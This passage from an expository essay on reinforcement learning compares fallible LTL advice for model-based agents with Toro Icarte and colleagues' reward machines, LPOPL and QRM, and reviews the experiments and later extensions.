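With α = 0, this is the original algorithm. With α = 1, the agent ignores the reward, gives every step a penalty of 1, and uses the guidance score as its first guess at the total penalty remaining. Values in between mix the two aims.

The mixture changes the task by lowering the penalty for nails. On the grid, an ordinary step still has a penalty of 1 whatever α is, since (1 − α) · 1 + α = 1, but the penalty for a nail falls from 10 to 10 − 9α. If α is 0.9, that is only 1.9, and the agent would cross nails that it ought to go round. The formulas don't make α shrink with experience. The authors may have avoided the problem by computing their test policies from the estimated rewards alone, as in the 2018 paper, but they don't say whether they did, and they don't give the value of α. Strehl and Littman's proof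 covers the algorithm without the advice terms, so this version has no guarantee of its own.

In the talk, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared it with plain MBIE-EB on the nail map over 15,000 steps, with each move failing one time in five. Advice to get the key, go to the door and avoid nails improved learning, and so did the same advice without the instruction to avoid nails. "Get the key" alone gave weaker early results, and the agent recovered from the advice "go to every nail". The deterministic test showed the same pattern, which suggests that advice helps even when moves sometimes fail.

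### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Both published experiments compare the method only with plain R-MAX, which has neither the advice nor the objects' coordinates. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the advice and how much from the coordinates.

Coordinates can help considerably even without a formula. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted reward shaping to learners such as R-MAX in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at its value, and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. R-MAX keeps its guarantee as long as Φ never underestimates a state's true value. Grzes and Kudenko (2009) tested this in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* on a maze with unreliable moves, using only the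 straight-line distance to the goal. Over 30 runs, the agent given these distances clearly outperformed plain R-MAX.

That would have been a natural second baseline for the 2018 paper. It might have done poorly on the nail map, where the distance to the door would pull an agent toward a lock it couldn't open, and that result would have been good evidence that "and then" is valuable. Shaping can also reduce exploration, whereas the advised agent keeps exploring until nothing is left untried, as Theorem 1 requires. Grzes and Kudenko explain that an accurate potential narrows the search, much as a good distance estimate does in route planning, so the agent can leave unpromising places unexplored.

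The agents advised to "go to every nail" had the same coordinates as the others but did worse early on, so the content of the advice clearly matters. These runs don't show how well an agent would do with the coordinates and no advice, because the formula actively pushes the agent in a bad direction.

Worse advice than this is possible. On a map with a large, useless side region, advice to go deep into it could keep the agent there for a long time, and Theorem 1 guarantees only that the delay is finite. In a related test from 2017, Toro Icarte and colleagues sent the agent to a place far from any optimal path on another map. They describe the results as comparable but omit them for lack of space.

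The authors wrote all the advice themselves, knowing the maps, the vocabulary and the distance function. They did not ask outsiders to write formulas, and they did not test honest mistakes such as naming the wrong key or writing "eventually" where "until" was needed. Anyone who wants to run these tests would probably have to rebuild the program, because Toro Icarte's web page links to code for most of his later papers but not for this one.

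## From fallible advice to reward machines

In July 2018, two months after the advice talk, the same four authors presented two more papers at conferences in Stockholm. Like the advice paper, both combine reinforcement learning with a labelling function and instructions that unfold over time. In these papers, however, the instruction defines the task, and the agent earns its reward by carrying out the instruction. On the nail map, the reward came from the grid and did not depend on the advice.

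### The formula becomes the task

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, start with the example of a household robot that has to learn several chores. Picking up dirty socks produces no reward by itself, so a person has to supply one. They propose that the person write each chore as an LTL formula. The agent then receives a reward of 1 at the moment an episode satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise.

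This restricts a person to co-safe formulas, meaning those that a finite stretch of behaviour can show to be true. "Eventually get the key" is co-safe, but "always avoid nails" is not, because the agent never finishes avoiding nails and so can never collect its reward. The person has to add an end point, as in "avoid nails until you are at the door". The advice paper didn't need one because following the advice earned no reward in itself.

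The agent tracks its progress by rewriting the formula after every step, so that only the outstanding part remains. This is called progression. To progress an atom, the agent replaces it with "true" or "false" according to the current label. "Next φ" becomes φ, and "φ until ψ" becomes

prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

where prog(φ) is the rewritten form of φ. When the agent reaches the key, these rules turn ♦(at(key) ∧ ○♦at(door)) into

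♦at(door) ∨ ♦(at(key) ∧ ○♦at(door))

The second half can be true only if the first half is, so the formula simplifies to ♦at(door). Progression therefore avoids the problem that the advice method's guidance formula could pull the agent back toward the key.

Before learning starts, the LPOPL algorithm (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning) progresses every task through every possible label and collects the resulting formulas. "Get b, then c" becomes "eventually c" once the agent gets b, and "get d, then c" becomes the same formula once it gets d. The agent therefore has three formulas to learn for these two tasks, which share "eventually c".

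The agent learns by Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps an estimate of Q\*(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning is also off-policy: it can learn about one policy from experience gathered while following another. The agent can therefore update its estimates for every formula after every step, as if each had been its task. If ψ progresses to ψ′ in the new state s′, the update is

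Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α · [r + γ max Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and r is 1 if the step completes ψ and 0 otherwise. If the step settles ψ as true or false, the future-reward term is zero.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on the ten crafting tasks that Andreas and colleagues devised for policy sketches. They used five random maps and five "adversarial" ones, chosen from 1,000 because they most heavily penalise an agent for optimising each subtask separately. LPOPL reached the best possible reward on all the tasks, while the hierarchical methods, which optimise subtasks separately, earned less. Early in training, LPOPL improved about as fast as the better hierarchical method, although it was learning 27 sets of values compared with eight.

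The researchers then removed the unnecessary ordering from the tasks, and the best achievable reward rose by 8%. The advice paper had only argued that a sketch forces an adviser to impose an order that doesn't matter, and this result measures how much reward is lost by doing so. The researchers also ran the sketch method, which failed on even the simplest task. They attributed the failure to the test conditions, since Andreas and colleagues had designed the method for a new map in every episode.

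### A machine that pays the reward

In the second Stockholm paper, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person specifies the automaton directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually hides both the transitions and the reward function from the agent. Assuming that the transitions are unknown is reasonable, but a programmer wrote the reward function, so there is less reason to hide it. A reward machine is a way of writing that function that also shows the agent the stages of the task.

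Given a set P of propositions, such as "at the coffee machine", a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state, where σ is the set of propositions that are true in the environment state the agent has just reached.
- δᵣ(u, u′) is the reward function that applies when the machine moves from u to u′. In a "simple" reward machine, it is just a number.

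In the paper's example, an agent in a grid of offices has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break them. The machine has four states:

| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | the agent reaches coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | the agent breaks a decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | the agent reaches the office | u₃ | 1 |
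| u₁: has coffee | the agent breaks a decoration | u₂ | 0 |

In all other cases, the machine stays where it is and gives no reward. It never leaves u₂ (failure) or u₃ (success).

The agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping into the office with coffee and 0 without it. If the environment's state records only the agent's position, the reward depends on the past, which an MDP doesn't allow. Adding the machine's state to the position gives an MDP again, because the machine's state records the part of the past that affects the reward. A reward machine has finite memory, so it can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, and it cannot keep an open-ended count of how often something has happened. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, 2024) extends the approach to a wider class of tasks.

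The learning algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate set of values for each machine state. After every step, the agent works out what the machine would have done from each of its states and updates all the values. LPOPL does the same update with formulas instead of machine states. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. It gets no reward, but the same step would have earned 1 in state u₁, so the agent raises the value of that step for u₁. When it later arrives with coffee, it has already learned something about the last part of the route.

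Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table. Unlike Theorem 1 in the advice paper, this result covers environments with random outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal policy after any finite number of steps.

They tested QRM on four tasks in the office grid, with 30 trials of 50,000 steps. QRM soon learned to do every task optimally, while ordinary Q-learning ran out of steps before finding an optimal policy. Two hierarchical methods converged to suboptimal policies. These methods learn a separate skill for each event, such as reaching coffee, and train it to be as quick as possible. Going to the nearest coffee machine can leave the agent with a longer walk to the office than going to the other one. One of these methods used the reward machine to discard irrelevant skills, so a lack of information about the task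 doesn't explain its result.

The plots probably make the gap look larger than it was. They show discounted reward with γ = 0.9, a measure that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues later abandoned in *Reward Machines* (2020). If the best policy takes 100 steps and a rival takes 104, the rival scores 0.66 relative to the best policy, or 0.41 with γ = 0.8. Measured by average reward per step, it scores 0.96.

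### What changed between the two methods

The reward machine resembles the automata in the advice paper, but the two have different jobs:

| | Advice method | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | the environment | the machine |
| Labelling function | given to the agent | given to the agent |
| Automaton | several small NFAs, each of which can be in several states at once | one deterministic machine, always in a single state |
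| Label on an edge | a formula | a formula and a reward |
| After a violation | the automaton returns to its previous states | the machine can withhold reward for the rest of the episode |
| Distance estimates | needed for every basic statement | not needed |
| Learning | model-based (a variant of R-MAX) | model-free (Q-learning) |
| Effect of a wrong instruction | slower learning | the agent learns the wrong task |

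Both methods avoid ruling out optimal policies, but this is a stronger property in the advice paper, because the advice can conflict with the reward and the agent must still find the best policy. A reward machine can't conflict with the reward because it defines the reward. QRM instead avoids the loss that hierarchical methods incur when they optimise each part of a task separately.

An advice automaton doesn't need to keep a record of violations. The reward machine for the coffee task has to record a broken decoration, because otherwise the agent would receive the full reward for a failed delivery.

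A reward machine also has to determine a single reward at each step, which is simplest if it is in only one state. Limiting it to one state at a time can require many states. A machine that gives a reward once the agent has visited all twelve cookies needs 4,096 states, which the advice method avoids by splitting the formula. QRM would have to keep a set of values for each state. When there are too many, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest updating the values for only a random subset of states at each step.

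Without distance estimates, the agent avoids the advice method's most demanding requirement but loses guidance on where to go. In the office grid, it knows that it needs coffee but not where to find it, so it reaches the first cup by chance. QRM helps the agent learn more from each step but doesn't guide its search.

In the nail map, the state already includes whether the agent has the key, so every reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward machine with one state can express any such reward function, and with one machine state and a single task, QRM is ordinary Q-learning. The reward machine would therefore not help with the problem the advice was meant to solve, unless someone split the task into more stages than its reward requires.

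The most important idea lost in the move from advice to reward machines is that the instruction may be wrong. If the door is already unlocked, an agent advised to "get the key, then go to the door" eventually learns to skip the key. If the same instruction is a reward machine, the agent keeps fetching the key because nothing else earns the reward. Fetching the key is optimal under this reward, so the agent can't discover the mistake through further experience.

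Toro Icarte and colleagues had made this distinction themselves when they called advice a recommendation rather than a task specification. In the 2020 article, they accept that designers get specifications wrong too, for instance by forgetting to penalise a harmful side effect. They mention a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and others to treat a hand-written reward function merely as evidence of what its designer wanted. The 2018 agent treats advice in a similar way. They concede that reward machines in general do not address the problem of wrong specifications.

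### How the authors describe the connection

Toro Icarte and colleagues do not describe the reward machine as an advice automaton with rewards added, though it resembles one. The reward machine paper cites the paper on LTL tasks but not the advice paper. In their 2020 article, they call LPOPL "QRM's predecessor" because both learn many subtasks in parallel from the same experience. They cite the advice work only in a long list of research on formal languages.

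The paper on LTL tasks cites the advice paper once, among examples of teaching by advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues contrast these examples with their own use of a formal language, which is odd, since the advice was in LTL too. At the end of the advice talk, they refer the audience to the paper on LTL tasks for a way to define tasks in the same language. The abstract of the doctoral thesis on Toro Icarte's web page is about reward machines and doesn't mention advice.

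The timing is also evidence against a simple succession. The paper on LTL tasks lists the advice paper as still to appear, and the reward machine paper lists the paper on LTL tasks as still to appear, so the authors were probably working on all three at around the same time. The papers share authors, a labelling function and an interest in instructions about time and order, which is good evidence of continuity but doesn't establish that reward machines developed from the advice method.

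### From formulas to machines

LTL soon returned as a way to write reward machines. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, argue that no single language suits every task. They propose translating the different languages into reward machines so that researchers don't need a new learning algorithm for each language. The translation first turns a formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts the sequences satisfying it, then attaches a reward to reaching an accepting state.

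For "get the key, then go to the door", the machine stays in its first state until the agent is at the key, stays in its second until the agent is at the door, and then gives the reward. Unlike the advice paper's automaton, this machine does not remain in a state after moving to the next one. Making the machine deterministic can, in the worst case, require a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues note that tools exist that work well in practice.

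They also add reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward as the machine gets closer to completing the task. This restores some of the guidance in the advice method, since both use the automaton to identify progress. But the shaping depends on the machine's state, not on distances in the grid, so the agent still has to find the key before it learns that finding it was useful.

Researchers have also tried to remove the need for people to write the machine. In a 2019 paper that Toro Icarte summarises on his web page, he and five co-authors show that an agent can learn a reward machine from experience. The agent sees only part of its environment and uses the machine as its memory. On three test environments, the method clearly outperformed three standard deep learning methods. *Learning and exploiting reward machines for reinforcement learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Imperial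 College London, extends the idea to machines that can call one another, as computer programs do. An agent could learn some of these hierarchies when it could not learn the equivalent single machine.

All of this still depends on the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues write in the 2020 article that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to. Li and colleagues took up that problem in 2024, and the 2026 papers described earlier show that researchers have not settled it.

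The 2020 article also leaves open how a model-based learner, such as the one in the advice paper, could use a reward machine. Its authors expect similar ideas to work there.

### Advice about the reward

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) combines fallible advice with reward automata. The agent is rewarded for behaviour that extends over time, as in the coffee task, but it isn't given the reward machine and has to learn the reward function from experience. A person can supply a set of deterministic automata that represent their beliefs about the reward, and these may be fragmentary, incomplete or wrong. Neider and colleagues prove that the agent still converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments, well-chosen advice reduced the number of training steps the agent needed and cut the computing time for learning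 the reward function by up to a factor of about 100.

Whereas advice in the 2018 paper recommends what the agent should do, advice here describes what earns the reward, and the agent has to discover from experience where the description is wrong. For the unlocked door, the 2018 adviser would say "get the key first", while the 2021 adviser would say "the door gives a reward only after you have the key". Either agent can eventually learn to go straight to the door, but an agent whose reward machine contained the same mistake never could.
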